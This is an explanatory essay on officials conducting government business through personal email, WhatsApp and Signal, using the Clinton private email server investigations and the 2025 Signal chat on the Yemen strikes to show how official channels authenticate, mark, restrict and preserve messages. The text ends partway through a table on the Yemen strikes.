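# Official business on personal accounts: private email, group chats, social-media orders, and what a government AI should do with them

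## What an official channel does

Governments give ministers and civil servants email accounts, phones and messaging systems for public work, but many also do some of that work on personal accounts, such as Gmail, a WhatsApp group or a social media page. Suppose a transport minister writes to the ministry's finance director, "Stop Friday's payment to the port contractor." The finance director may well obey whether the message comes through the ministry's email system or by WhatsApp from the minister's private phone. If it was sent through the email system, the ministry has a copy, can establish which account gave the order and when, and knows who could read it. For a WhatsApp message, the ministry has to rely on the finance director's word and whatever is still on the two phones.

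### Office, person and channel

An office is a public position with powers and duties set by law, and it outlasts whoever holds it. The officeholder is the person in that position at a given time. The U.S. Justice Department's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) similarly defines a federal office as a position that carries some of the government's sovereign power by legal authority and is "continuing".

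The power to stop the port payment belongs to the office. When a reshuffle moves the minister to another job, that power passes to the successor the same day, but the old minister keeps the private phone, with its number and contacts. *WhatsApp in government* (2022), a study by the Institute for Government think tank that draws on interviews with current and former members of the government, reports that British ministers and their political advisers often carry on using the phone and number they had before they entered government.

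An official channel is an account, network or procedure that the government controls and has approved for official business. A personal channel is an account, device or app that the officeholder controls privately. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British freedom-of-information regulator, gives examples of personal channels in its guidance *Official information held in non-corporate communications channels*. They include private email, WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram accounts, direct messages on social media, and texts or voice recordings on private phones.

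WhatsApp on a government phone is hard to classify. In 2022, 31% of Treasury staff in London had access to the app on their work phones. The UK government's *Using non-corporate communication channels (e.g. WhatsApp, private email, SMS) for government business* (2023) defines a government system as one that the department oversees and that gives it "corporate access" to the information inside. Anything else, including WhatsApp on any device, is a "non-corporate communication channel". The UK government's *Terms of Reference for an Independent Review*, which set up an inquiry now under way, use a looser working definition of any means of communication that the government does not provide for, and leave the formal definition to the reviewer. The access test is more useful because it depends on whether the institution can reach a message without the officeholder's help.

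A record is a document or message about official business that the law requires the government to keep. The U.S. Code's *Definition of records* covers all recorded information, "regardless of form or characteristics", that a federal agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of the information itself. A WhatsApp message can therefore be a record, just as a signed memorandum can.

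Many messages are not worth keeping. The Institute for Government describes a 2020 freedom-of-information request for a Scottish minister's WhatsApp exchanges with her private office, which turned up messages that included a postponed catch-up and a request for takeaway gnocchi. British officials have to save "significant" information, meaning information that materially affects the direction of a piece of work or gives evidence of a material change in a situation, as an order to stop a payment would.

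### The four jobs

An official channel helps prove who is speaking, marks the message as an act of the office, limits who can read it, and keeps a copy that the institution controls. People who use one every day rarely need to think about these functions because a single login handles them all.

Authentication means establishing that a message comes from the person it appears to come from. An official account helps with this because a ministry opens it for someone it has hired or sworn in and closes it when that person leaves. *Office of the Secretary* (2016), a report by the State Department Office of Inspector General, notes that US federal security standards have required agencies since 2006 to keep audit records of their systems. Investigators can use such records to reconstruct which account did what. On WhatsApp, a finance director is identified by a phone number and a name that the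 director probably typed in. This is weaker evidence of identity, though a thread that goes back years strengthens it somewhat. An official account isn't conclusive either, because a private secretary with access to the minister's mailbox or a thief with the password can write in the minister's name.

An official channel shows that a minister is writing as a minister. This matters because the same person is usually also a member of parliament, a party politician and somebody's friend, and talks to the same colleagues in all those roles. The UK government leaves personal, political, constituency and parliamentary conversations outside its rules on messaging, but then has to deal with the ones that "drift" into government business. Staff know that an email from the ministry's system, copied to the minister's private office, is an instruction, whereas a late-evening WhatsApp message could be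 an instruction, a complaint or a passing thought.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Downing Street ran several overlapping WhatsApp groups, and half of a team would find that the other half had already had the conversation. "You didn't know what time people had taken decisions," an official told Politico, as quoted by the Institute for Government. An official email address marks a message as official, but it can't settle the legal question of whether the sender had actual or merely apparent authority. Actual authority is power given by law or a superior. Apparent authority is power that outsiders reasonably believe the sender has because of how the institution has presented the sender.

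When people call an app secure, they usually mean that it limits who can read a message. Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so the companies that carry the messages cannot read them. The UK government considers such apps likely to be safer than consumer email, but it bars SECRET and TOP SECRET material from them. The Pentagon allows classified information only on classified networks or under encryption approved by the National Security Agency.

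This caution is needed because encryption protects a message as it travels between phones but doesn't control who holds the phones or who is in the group. In 2025, someone mistakenly added a journalist to the Signal chat on the Yemen strikes. Leaving out someone who should be in a group gets less attention but may do as much harm to ordinary government. People can set up a WhatsApp group without following any procedure, and the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, joined one of the Downing Street pandemic groups only after it had started.

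Of the four jobs an official channel does, keeping a copy is the one legislators have written most about. American agency heads must make and preserve records that document their agency's decisions and essential transactions. In Britain, government communications belong to the Crown, and an official who has them on a private account holds them on the department's behalf. But the department may not know where they are. When the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the health department's use of private channels in the pandemic, the department had to send staff a questionnaire to learn where its own information was. The answers identified 29 private WhatsApp accounts, 17 private text accounts, eight private email accounts and one LinkedIn account (*Behind the screens*, 2022).

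Sending an email from a private account to a colleague's official address is not enough to preserve it as a record. Representatives of two former US secretaries of state, Colin Powell and Hillary Clinton, who used a private email server, said the secretaries had written to staff at their government addresses. The State Department Office of Inspector General rejected this as a way of preserving records. Employees are responsible for preserving the emails they send and receive, and the department's email system at the time lacked the features for long-term storage.

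Congress has since passed a law to keep such records from going missing. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure requirement for official business conducted using non-official electronic messaging accounts* requires an official who creates or sends a record from a private account to copy their own official account at the time, or forward a complete copy to it within 20 days. An intentional violation is grounds for discipline. But the law only ensures that a copy is kept. If the transport minister forwards the WhatsApp order on day 20, the archive is complete, but the finance director who stopped the payment on day one had no better evidence of who was asking.

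A channel can do some of these jobs and fail at others, as the port payment shows. Suppose the minister sends the order from the ministry's own system, but the contract leaves the decision to an independent regulator. The message is genuine and well recorded, but the minister had no power to give the order. If the minister does have that power but sends the order as a disappearing message from a private phone, the order is genuine and authorised, but the message is soon deleted. If an intruder sends the order from the minister's unlocked laptop, the ministry's archive will keep a perfect copy of a forgery. And a valid order from the right person can still go to a chat group that still includes the contractor's lobbyist. Checking only whether the app was secure would catch this last problem but miss most of the others.

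### Why officials go around official systems

Almost every explanation of why officials use private channels mentions speed first. A former British minister told the Institute for Government that their office had sent requests to Downing Street officials for the views of a political adviser there, without result. The minister then messaged the adviser on WhatsApp and got an answer, and the department could get on with its work.

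Official tools often cannot do what the job needs. When Powell arrived at the State Department in 2001, its email system reached only the department's own staff, so he had a private line installed and used a personal account to write to people outside. In Britain, each department still arranges its own IT. Durrant points out in *Using WhatsApp in government should come with clear responsibilities* that no instant-messaging system spans them, and WhatsApp fills the gap.

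The Pentagon's technology office conceded in comments printed in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) that current systems do not fully meet military commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners. Early in the pandemic, some Pentagon staff worked from home using personal laptops and unauthorised video apps because parts of the department were not ready for remote work. At the State Department, eleven of the staff who answered a questionnaire about John Kerry's time as secretary had used personal accounts or devices for official business, usually because the internet failed while they were travelling.

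Some officials want a single device. Three former British health ministers told the Information Commissioner's Office that using one account for ministerial, parliamentary and political work often helped them keep up. One of them, Lord Bethell, described answering emails about several parts of his role while he sat in the House of Lords. This seems innocent, but the account is convenient because the roles share it, and for the same reason people can no longer tell from the account which messages are official.

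Privacy is a more mixed motive. Ministers can reasonably use a personal phone for party business, which civil servants should not be handling. Pentagon staff sometimes chose outside apps because the apps looked secure, though the department expressly rejects that reason in its rules. Others like having more control: an interviewee could agree a quotation directly with a journalist and skip the press office, and someone who sets up a chat group can deliberately leave a colleague out.

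Some officials may also want to avoid disclosure, since departments don't normally search private phones when a journalist or an inquiry asks for documents. It is difficult to tell this motive from the choice of app alone, because other officials use the same apps to save time. What an official does with the messages afterwards is better evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office found that all the health ministers it had served with formal demands for information were regularly copying material to government accounts, which does not look like concealment. It also judged that they had probably made mistakes in keeping the public record, given the scale of private messaging.

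Durrant partly defends even disappearing messages: "the spoken word is the original disappearing message", and government has always relied partly on talk that left no record. That seems right for the informal discussion ministers have before they reach a decision. The defence is weaker for the decision itself, which other people have to carry out and auditors have to find, and Durrant also wants decisions properly recorded.

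The rules allow some use of private channels. Using one does not in itself break British freedom-of-information or data-protection law. British officials may arrange meetings on a private phone, but may send anything significant from one only in exceptional circumstances, and should report it when they do. The Pentagon permits an exception when there is an emergency or other critical mission need, official systems are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and the use serves the government's mission.

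It is less clear who can approve an exception. A 2023 Pentagon memorandum required final approval from a senior security official in the technology office, but the March 2025 version of the main instruction left that procedure out, and the technology office has acknowledged the confusion. Britain's rules may change soon. In July 2026, the government appointed Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, to review them (Dunton, 2026, *Ministers launch review of ‘non-corporate comms channels’ in government*), and he is due to report in early 2027. For now, a finance director who receives an order from a minister's private phone cannot tell from the channel alone whether the minister has broken a rule, let alone whether the order is valid.

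Software increasingly does work like the finance director's. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as email, databases and other software, rather than only answering questions. Its principal is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. A finance director who doubts a WhatsApp message can ring the minister's office or wait until morning, but an agent connected to the payment system could act within seconds. Whoever deploys the agent therefore has to decide beforehand which channels a principal can use to give it orders.

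## The Clinton private email server

Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state from January 2009 to February 2013, never used a State Department email account of her own. She used a private account for official email, and its server was in her family's house in Chappaqua, New York, throughout her term. The New York Times revealed the account in March 2015. The FBI, two inspectors general and the State Department's security bureau later investigated, so the public knows a great deal about how the arrangement worked.

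### How the system worked

According to the FBI's summary of the evidence, *Clinton E-Mail Investigation* (2016), Justin Cooper, an aide to former president Bill Clinton, bought the first server, an Apple machine, in about 2007 to handle email for the former president's staff. He had it set up in the Chappaqua basement the next year. On 13 January 2009, eight days before Hillary Clinton took office, the domain clintonemail.com was registered with Cooper as its contact. A domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign, and whoever controls it decides which computer receives the mail.

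The Apple machine was old and delivered mail to BlackBerry phones unreliably. Cooper brought in Bryan Pagliano, an IT specialist from Clinton's 2008 presidential campaign, who built a replacement partly out of the campaign's leftover computers. The two men installed it in the basement in March 2009. One machine ran Microsoft Exchange, a standard office mail program, and another relayed messages to and from BlackBerrys. Cooper then changed the domain's public routing entry so that all mail for clintonemail.com went to the new server. Pagliano told the FBI he had thought the server was for the former president's staff.

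When Clinton wrote to an aide at a state.gov address, the message went from her BlackBerry to the server at her home in Chappaqua, and then over the internet to the department's mail system, where it arrived like mail from any outside sender. The aide's mailbox held a copy of that message, but the only complete set of her messages stayed on the home server.

Cooper, who never worked for the State Department, reset passwords and helped users. Pagliano looked after the software, from May 2009 while also holding a political appointment in the department's technology bureau. The Clintons paid him separately. His supervisors told the department's Office of Inspector General that they had not known he was supporting the secretary's email during working hours. In October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy cut power around New York and the server went down, he asked department technicians whether they could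 help. They said they couldn't, because the server was private.

Pagliano's system backed up the whole server to an external drive once a week and saved the changes daily, but it deleted the oldest backups as the drive filled up. The oldest backup the FBI could obtain dated from June 2013, almost five months after Clinton left office.

### What copies the department held

Staff in the secretary's office were supposed to print any email that counted as a record and file the copy, but they did so only sporadically. In 2009 the department introduced software for saving such emails electronically. The secretary's office chose not to use it, partly because it feared that too many people would be able to read sensitive material. When senior officials left, technicians saved their mailboxes as data files without a consistent index. The inspector general's staff waited two to three months for some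 mailboxes they requested, and found that some files were corrupted, empty or locked with passwords nobody knew.

Even when the department had a copy of a Clinton email, finding it required knowing whose mailbox to search. The department might have no copy at all if she had written to someone outside government or to an aide using a private account. Four members of her immediate staff used personal email extensively for work, and in 2015 they handed over nearly 72,000 pages of it. One of them had averaged nine such emails per working day.

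### Warnings inside the department

Department technicians offered Clinton an official address when she arrived, and her staff declined it. The question came up again in November 2010 because department employees were not receiving her emails. Her deputy chief of staff for operations, Huma Abedin, suggested either putting her on department email or giving the department her address so her messages would stop going to spam. Clinton was willing to have a separate address or device, but wrote, "I don't want any risk of the personal being accessible."

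She got neither. In December, Pagliano and the department's technicians went through the server's logs together and fixed the fault, although nobody at the department had approved the system.

Clinton's reply is some of the best evidence of her motives, because she wrote it to a close aide at the time. She wanted to keep her personal mail private, which is reasonable, and she did not object to having an official account. But a separate official account would have both protected her personal mail and preserved the department's records, and neither she nor her staff followed through on the idea.

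In late 2010, two technicians who served the secretary's office separately raised their concerns with its technology director, John Bentel. One said the account could contain records that the law required the department to keep. According to that technician, Bentel replied that department lawyers had approved the system and that the matter was closed. The other said Bentel told staff never to speak of the system again. The inspector general found no evidence that any lawyer had reviewed the system.

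Bentel denied to the FBI that employees had raised concerns with him, and said he had not known during Clinton's term that she used a private account for official business. The FBI (2016) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it had treated the contradiction as outside the scope of its investigation. The employees' accounts are hard to dismiss because the two described separate meetings. Bentel's denial also fits badly with an email he sent in August 2011, when Clinton's BlackBerry had stopped working and her aides were discussing a replacement. He warned them that mail sent to a department address for her would be open to freedom-of-information searches.

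Stephen Mull, the department's executive secretary, had proposed giving her two devices that month, one of them with a department account, and had given the same warning about disclosure. Abedin rejected the idea. She later told the FBI that it had made no sense to move all of Clinton's mail and contacts to a phone she would use for a few days, and that she had always assumed work emails were open to disclosure whatever account they were in. The emails about the replacement do not mention any need to move mail or contacts, and they do not show whether the prospect of disclosure influenced the decision.

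### Information requests that missed the account

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency has 20 working days to respond. In December 2012, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked the State Department for records showing how many email accounts Clinton had and whether outsiders could identify them as hers. The group had just learned that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency used an account under another name. In May 2013, the department replied that it had found no records.

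The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of State's FOIA Processes* (2016) reconstructs what happened. An analyst spent an hour searching the department's cables and a database of memoranda. It appears nobody searched any email, although the request was about email. At the time, dozens of senior officials were exchanging messages with Clinton at her private address. Her chief of staff, Cheryl Mills, knew about the request and asked staff to follow it up, but investigators found no sign that she or any other senior official checked the answer. They also found no sign that the people who wrote the answer knew about the account.

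The reply was false, though the people who drafted it may have believed it. Officials who knew about the account did not correct them. In the summer of 2014, after the department had found messages to and from Clinton's private address, staff looked at the 2013 reply four times and left it unchanged. They told the inspector general that the department does not usually revise closed requests.

Some of the department's failures had causes other than private email. In March 2010 the Associated Press (AP) asked for Clinton's calendars and schedules, which department staff had created and held. The request stalled for years. The AP resubmitted it in 2013 and sued in March 2015, and that July the department disclosed that it had found at least 4,440 records. By June 2015 the department had received 240 requests relating to Clinton. It had answered three within 20 working days, and 177 were still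 open. Before 2011 the secretary's office rarely searched email accounts, and afterwards it generally did so only if a request mentioned email or asked for "all records".

A better search could have found the emails in department mailboxes but could not have reached the server in Chappaqua, because the act neither requires nor authorises agencies to search private accounts. The official who had handled these requests for the secretary's office since 2006 could not remember ever receiving an email from a personal account in response to a search.

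### The return, the sorting and the deletions

Department staff came across Clinton's private address in June 2013, while gathering documents for congressional committees investigating the 2012 attack on US diplomatic facilities in Benghazi, Libya. Senior officials discussed what the records law required of them but did not tell the National Archives that records might be missing, as they should have. The department approached Clinton's representatives in the summer of 2014 and sent formal letters to four former secretaries that autumn. On 5 December 2014 Clinton returned about 30,000 emails, printed on some 55,000 pages.

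Clinton's own lawyers had decided which emails to return. By then a Denver company, Platte River Networks, was running her email. According to emptywheel's *Hillary Clinton Investigation Timeline*, Mills, now acting for Clinton, first had the company export only mail exchanged with .gov addresses, and in September 2014 asked it to include the rest. There were reportedly more than 60,000 emails in all. In *Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey on the Investigation*, Comey (2016) said the lawyers had relied on search terms and header information, such as sender and subject line, instead of reading every message.

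The method was quick, but FBI agents later found several thousand work-related emails that Clinton had not returned. Some were in the mailboxes of officials she had written to, and others survived as fragments in the unused disk space of a retired server. Comey thought more were probably lost for good, because the lawyers had deleted everything they did not return and had cleaned their devices thoroughly. He was reasonably confident that the sorting involved no intentional misconduct, though investigators could not fully reconstruct it.

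Clinton returned no emails she had received before 18 March 2009 or sent before 13 April. She was using email for work in those weeks, because the Defense Department later produced 19 messages between her and General David Petraeus. Her representative said she no longer had the emails because she had been changing addresses. The gap falls largely in the period before the new server was running. The old Apple machine later became a workstation for household staff, and its hard drive was thrown away in 2014, so the FBI could not check what it had held.

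The last deletion, in late March 2015, was the most damaging. In December 2014, after the emails had been returned, Mills told Platte River that Clinton no longer needed emails more than 60 days old. Paul Combetta, the technician named in a timeline by the Senate Judiciary Committee's majority staff, was supposed to change the server's settings but forgot. In March 2015 the account's existence became public, and the House committee on Benghazi asked for her emails to be preserved. Mills mentioned that request in an email to Platte River on 9 March. East Idaho News' *FBI releases Hillary Clinton email report* reports that between 25 and 31 March the technician realised his mistake and deleted her archived mailbox from the server.

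The instruction to delete therefore came before the preservation request, and the technician carried it out afterward. This sequence suggests a careless technician more than a plan by Clinton to defy the committee. It also shows how much depended on this one employee of a small private company, who destroyed a mailbox that a forgotten setting had preserved for three months.

### Five secretaries compared

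In its main review, published in May 2016, the State Department Office of Inspector General compared Clinton with her three predecessors and her successor. Investigators read the rules in force under each secretary, searched paper and electronic files, sent questionnaires to staff and interviewed dozens of current and former employees. Clinton was the only one of the five secretaries to decline an interview. Eight former employees also declined, including several of her closest aides. The inspector general cannot compel former employees to give interviews.

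| Secretary | Email used for official business | What happened to work email on private accounts | Staff questionnaires returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madeleine Albright, 1997–2001 | None | None found | 8 of 13 |
| Colin Powell, 2001–2005 | Private commercial account | Kept and returned nothing | 6 of 18 |
| Condoleezza Rice, 2005–2009 | None | None found | 9 of 23 |
| Hillary Clinton, 2009–2013 | Private account on a home server | Returned about 30,000 emails, with gaps | 5 of 26 |
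| John Kerry, 2013–2017 | Department account, occasionally a private one | Copied or forwarded to the department, by his account | 30 of 36 |

The low response rates weaken the comparison of staff habits, particularly for Clinton's office. The findings about the secretaries are firmer because they rest on documents, interviews and the written rules. The inspector general concluded that both Powell and Clinton had broken the department's policies on records. Each should have printed and filed work emails, or at least surrendered them on leaving office. The National Archives considered that Clinton's return of emails, though late, had mitigated her failure. Powell had returned nothing, and by May 2016 he had not answered a request to ask his email provider whether it still had his messages. The inspector general also blamed long-standing weaknesses in the department that went well beyond any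 one secretary.

Clinton fared worse than Powell on security. During Powell's term, the rules were changing quickly and few people understood the risks, although the department already banned privately owned computers from its offices. Senior officials knew about his account and discussed with him how to bring the internet to everyone's desk. From 2005, department policy was that staff should do normal daily business on an authorised system, and by Clinton's term the guidance was much more detailed.

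The inspector general found that a third official, Scott Gration, the ambassador to Kenya, had worked entirely outside the department's systems. In 2011 he authorised himself and his embassy to use commercial email for daily business. The security bureau offered him an expert's help and then sent a cable telling him to stop. When he carried on, the department began disciplinary proceedings over this and other infractions, and he resigned before they finished. Investigators found no other case in which the department had tried to discipline a senior official for working outside its systems.

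### Clinton's defence

Clinton told the FBI that she had used a personal account and BlackBerry for convenience. Abedin said more specifically that the department would not allow personal email on its phones, so Clinton would have had to carry two devices if she used an official phone. Clinton also argued publicly that the department had allowed the arrangement, that her predecessors had done the same and that she had complied with every rule. FactCheck.org's *IG Report on Clinton's Emails* compared these statements with the inspector general's findings.

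Clinton's claim that her email arrangement was allowed is partly true of the personal account but not of the private server. No rule banned occasional use of personal email for work, provided the records were preserved. But the inspector general found no evidence that Clinton had asked anyone to approve a private server or her exclusive use of a personal account. The officials then in charge of technology and security said she had been required to consult their offices, and that those offices would not have approved. Her campaign spokesman, Brian Fallon, accepted after the review that the server had not been allowed. He said it had not occurred to her that a private server was so different from a commercial account.

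Officials said in 2016 that approval "would not" have come, but this is somewhat uncertain because they were describing how their offices would have answered a request nobody made. The cable to Gration supports their account. But Gration was an ambassador, and it is less certain that the same offices would have refused the secretary of state, who was their boss.

Clinton's appeal to precedent depends on Powell, because Albright and Rice did not use private email for work and Kerry, her successor, did so infrequently. Powell's case helps her somewhat, since he also relied on a private account and kept worse records than she did. Two days after taking office, she asked him about his BlackBerry use. He warned her that her emails could become official records if people learned she used one for business, and said he had got by partly through "not using systems that captured the data". Clinton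 told the FBI that his reply had not influenced her. The dates partly support her, since clintonemail.com had already existed for ten days.

She also said her private address was common knowledge in the department because anyone she emailed could see it. Many officials wrote to her there, but some told the FBI that the sender field showed only the letter "H", and most of those the FBI interviewed said they had not known about the server. Abedin and Mills also said they learned of the server only after Clinton's term. Abedin's claim is difficult to believe, because in January 2011 Cooper emailed her, as deputy chief of staff for operations, to say he had shut the server down during an attempted hack. Knowing about the address did not amount to approving it, and each official who received an email from "H" could assume that somebody else had checked that it was allowed.

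The inspector general also rejected Clinton's last argument, that copies in her staff's government mailboxes were enough. Fallon conceded that the department had not saved everything, but said Clinton had believed at the time that it did. She may well have believed it, since Powell's representative remembered department staff saying the same thing when Powell left office.

### Classified information and the decision not to charge

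The FBI's investigation began in July 2015, after the inspector general for the intelligence agencies referred the case. Agents read all the emails that Clinton had returned and sent any that might contain classified information to the agencies it might have come from. Those agencies judged that 110 emails, in 52 email chains, had contained classified information when Clinton sent or received them. Eight chains contained Top Secret information, 36 Secret and eight Confidential, the lowest level. The agencies found three more such emails among the several thousand work emails that the FBI recovered elsewhere. Officials classified about 2,000 other emails as Confidential only later, when they reviewed them for release.

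The FBI's written summary gives a higher total, 81 email chains. Comey's figure of 52 covers only the emails that Clinton returned, and the agencies were still sending their decisions while the FBI compiled its totals.

Using a State Department account would not have made these messages lawful, because the department's ordinary email was also unclassified. Comey criticized the private server for lacking the full-time security staff of a government system, or even of a commercial service such as Gmail. He called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless" and said that any reasonable person in her position should have known that an unclassified system was the wrong place for some of the conversations.

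Comey nevertheless recommended against charges on 5 July 2016, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch accepted the recommendation the next day. One federal law makes it a felony to mishandle defence information through "gross negligence", even without intent, so the difficult question was whether extreme carelessness met that standard. The FBI told the Senate that Comey had meant "extremely careless" in its everyday sense. It understood that the Justice Department had charged only one person under that provision in 99 years, in a case with signs of espionage. There were also doubts about whether it was constitutional to punish someone who did not know they were doing wrong.

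Past prosecutions had involved deliberate mishandling, large quantities of material that suggested intent, disloyalty or obstruction of justice. Petraeus, for example, had given highly sensitive information to someone with no right to see it and then lied to the FBI. Investigators found nothing comparable in Clinton's case. Very few of her emails carried classification markings, and the three discussed in the FBI's letter had only a "(C)" beside a paragraph deep in a forwarded chain. Comey added that a serving employee who did the same could expect security or administrative penalties, but these were largely unavailable because Clinton had left government.

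On 28 October, eleven days before the presidential election in which Clinton was a candidate, Comey told Congress that agents had found more emails that appeared relevant. On 6 November he wrote that the FBI had not changed its conclusion (Ballotpedia's *Hillary Clinton email investigation* gives the sequence).

Those announcements led the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General to review the investigators' conduct. *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018) examined Comey's statements, the immunity agreements with witnesses and the terms on which the FBI had obtained the lawyers' laptops. It criticised Comey for announcing his recommendation without telling his superiors, but found no evidence that political bias had affected the prosecutors' decision not to charge Clinton. It also found that Comey had used a personal Gmail account for unclassified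 FBI business.

The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security finished its own review in 2019. It looked for breaches of security rules by employees, which can lead to discipline even when they are not crimes. The bureau counted 588 violations, held 38 current and former officials responsible for 91 of them, and could not attribute the other 497 to anyone. It found no persuasive evidence of systematic, deliberate mishandling of classified information.

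### Which safeguards failed

The private server failed most plainly at keeping a copy, one of the four jobs of an official channel. The State Department had no complete set of Clinton's email during her term, did not ask for one until more than a year after she left, and then had to accept a selection made by her lawyers. Lawsuits to recover the rest went on for years.

The department also lost control over who could read the messages. Cooper, who did not work for the government, could reset passwords on the secretary's account. After Platte River took over in 2013, the Clintons asked for backups to stay on local equipment, but the backup supplier mistakenly copied the server to its own cloud storage until August 2015. It is still unknown whether a foreign government also gained access. The FBI found no direct evidence of a successful hack, but would not have expected to find any, and it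 never obtained the 13 mobile devices it believed Clinton might have used with the account. It did find that hostile actors had broken into the private accounts of people she regularly wrote to.

Authentication was less of a problem, mainly because Clinton's correspondents knew her. Abedin, Mills and a third aide, Jake Sullivan, sent 68% of the emails that reached her directly, and such colleagues could recognise her style or ask her in person. For people who knew her less well, the letter "H" was weak evidence that an email came from her. Clinton had the same difficulty with other people's private accounts. In May 2011 she received a message with a suspicious link from the personal account of one of her under secretaries, and wrote back, "Is this really from you?" Her reply went to the same account, so an intruder could have answered it.

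Clinton's staff treated emails from her private account as messages from the secretary of state. Her aides knew which emails were instructions, and they passed information between her and the rest of the department. Problems arose later, when someone who had not been part of the conversations had to use search terms to separate official messages from personal ones.

The department had an official account for sending messages from the secretary to all employees. Technical staff wrote those messages, and the account could not receive replies. In June 2011 the department also sent a cable under Clinton's name to every diplomatic post, advising staff to avoid doing official business on personal email. Clinton told the FBI she did not remember the cable, but it carried the authority of her office and, unlike most of her own emails, went straight into the department's files.

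## The 2025 Signal chat on the Yemen strikes

On 15 March 2025, at about 13:45 Washington time, US forces began air and missile strikes on the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Two hours earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had posted the strike timetable in a Signal group chat from his personal phone. The chat had 19 members, including Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic. Goldberg published his first article on the chat nine days after the strikes, much sooner than the six years it took for Clinton's private account to reach the news.

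The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee then asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) drew on sworn interviews with ten current and former officials, the classified emails about the strikes, and two copies of the chat. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a one-page statement. Investigators compared his conduct with the department's rules and did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime.

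### How the group came together

Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, created the group and called it "Houthi PC small group". PC stands for principals committee, the president's most senior national security officials. The group's members included Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, CIA director John Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Waltz told members the group was for coordination over the next 72 hours and asked each to name a staff contact.

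Waltz also added Goldberg, which *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal* (Klepper, Toropin and Finley, 2025) describes as inadvertent. The group did not include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the only military officer who attends the principals committee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Atlantic releases the Signal chat showing Hegseth's detailed attack plans* (2025). The acting chairman, Admiral Christopher Grady, did receive the military's classified emails about the strikes.

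After the strikes, Goldberg left the chat, and Signal displayed the notice "Jeff Goldberg left the group". The notice appears in screenshots that officials took of Hegseth's phone on 27 March. Nobody in the chat commented on it. Vance sent the next message more than a week later: "This chat's kind of dead. Anything going on?"

### How the debate ended

On the morning of 14 March, the day before the strikes, Waltz told the group to look in their "high side inboxes", meaning their accounts on classified networks, for the conclusions of an earlier meeting and tasks based on the president's guidance. Formal paperwork was therefore already moving through official channels when the members began to debate on Signal whether to strike.

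Vance thought the group was making a mistake. He wrote that 3 percent of US trade passed through the Suez Canal, compared with 40 percent of Europe's, and that the public might not understand why the strikes were necessary. He also worried about oil prices and doubted that the president realised how inconsistent the strikes were with his message on Europe. He suggested waiting a month. Joe Kent, Gabbard's staff contact, agreed that the timing was not urgent. Ratcliffe wrote that a delay would not hurt the CIA and would give it time to find better starting points for watching Houthi leaders.

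Hegseth encouraged Vance to take his concerns to the president but argued for going ahead. He worried that if they waited, the plan might leak and make the administration look indecisive, or Israel might act first. In the chat, which Goldberg was reading, he promised to enforce "100% OPSEC" (operational security, or keeping plans from an adversary) if they did pause.

Waltz added that only the United States could reopen the shipping lanes. Vance gave way, telling Hegseth "let's go" if Hegseth thought they should do it. Hegseth still described the matter as open, since the president had another 24 hours to decide. Then a member who appeared on Goldberg's phone only as "S M" wrote, "As I heard it, the president was clear: green light". The argument stopped after S M added that Egypt and Europe should soon learn what Washington expected in return.

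The message was a colleague's recollection of what the president had said, but members treated it in the chat as a presidential decision. The sender did not say when the president had spoken or whether he had known about Vance's objections, and nobody in the chat asked. Some members may have been at the same meeting and remembered it the same way, and Vance may have called the president afterwards.

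The author, shown as "S M", was almost certainly Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff. Goldberg's copy of the chat shows Waltz adding "S M", while screenshots from Hegseth's phone show Waltz adding "Stephen Miller". The other members probably knew who was writing, but the display name was weak evidence because Signal users choose their own. By the time officials took the screenshots, the same account's name had changed to "SM 76" and Ratcliffe's to "John". Even if the members identified S M correctly, a deputy chief of staff is not in the military chain of command, which runs from the president through the defence secretary to the commander in the region.

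The order to the armed forces went down that chain. The inspector general's list of classified sources includes checklists for carrying out the strikes and a fragmentary order (a short order that amends an earlier one) that Central Command issued on 14 March. Central Command, then led by General Michael Kurilla, runs US military operations in the Middle East. The text of these documents remains secret, so outsiders cannot see when or how the president gave his final approval.

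On the day of the strikes, Hegseth had a call with Kurilla at 11:35. Nine minutes later he told the chat that he had just confirmed with Central Command that the mission was a "GO". He was reporting on an operation already under way, and nothing in the inspector general's account suggests that any military unit acted on a Signal message. But senior officials used the chat to settle among themselves whether the president had decided, and it gave them weaker evidence of his decision than the forces received before they flew.

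### The secure systems running at the same time

At 20:54 on 14 March, Kurilla had emailed the strike plan to Hegseth's office and Grady over SIPRNET, the Pentagon's network for information up to the SECRET level, which applies when disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. The email was also labeled NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals from seeing it. Hegseth's staff put a copy in his information packet for the next morning, with the classification at the top and bottom of every page.

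Hegseth spent 15 March at his residence at Fort McNair in Washington, in a temporary secure room for classified work, and talked to Central Command from there over classified systems. Two aides were with him, a junior military assistant and a "personal communicator" from the team that handles the secretary's communications. A communicator is always on duty with the secretary and can connect him to senior officials anywhere in the world by classified or unclassified voice and text, so Hegseth had help on hand to send this kind of message securely.

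The two sets of communications ran side by side:

| Washington time | Official channels | Signal chat |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March, morning | Conclusions and tasks go to classified inboxes | Members debate a delay; S M reports a "green light" |
| 14 March, 20:54 | Kurilla emails the strike plan | |
| 15 March, 11:35 | Hegseth has a call with Kurilla | |
| 11:44 | | Hegseth posts the timetable |
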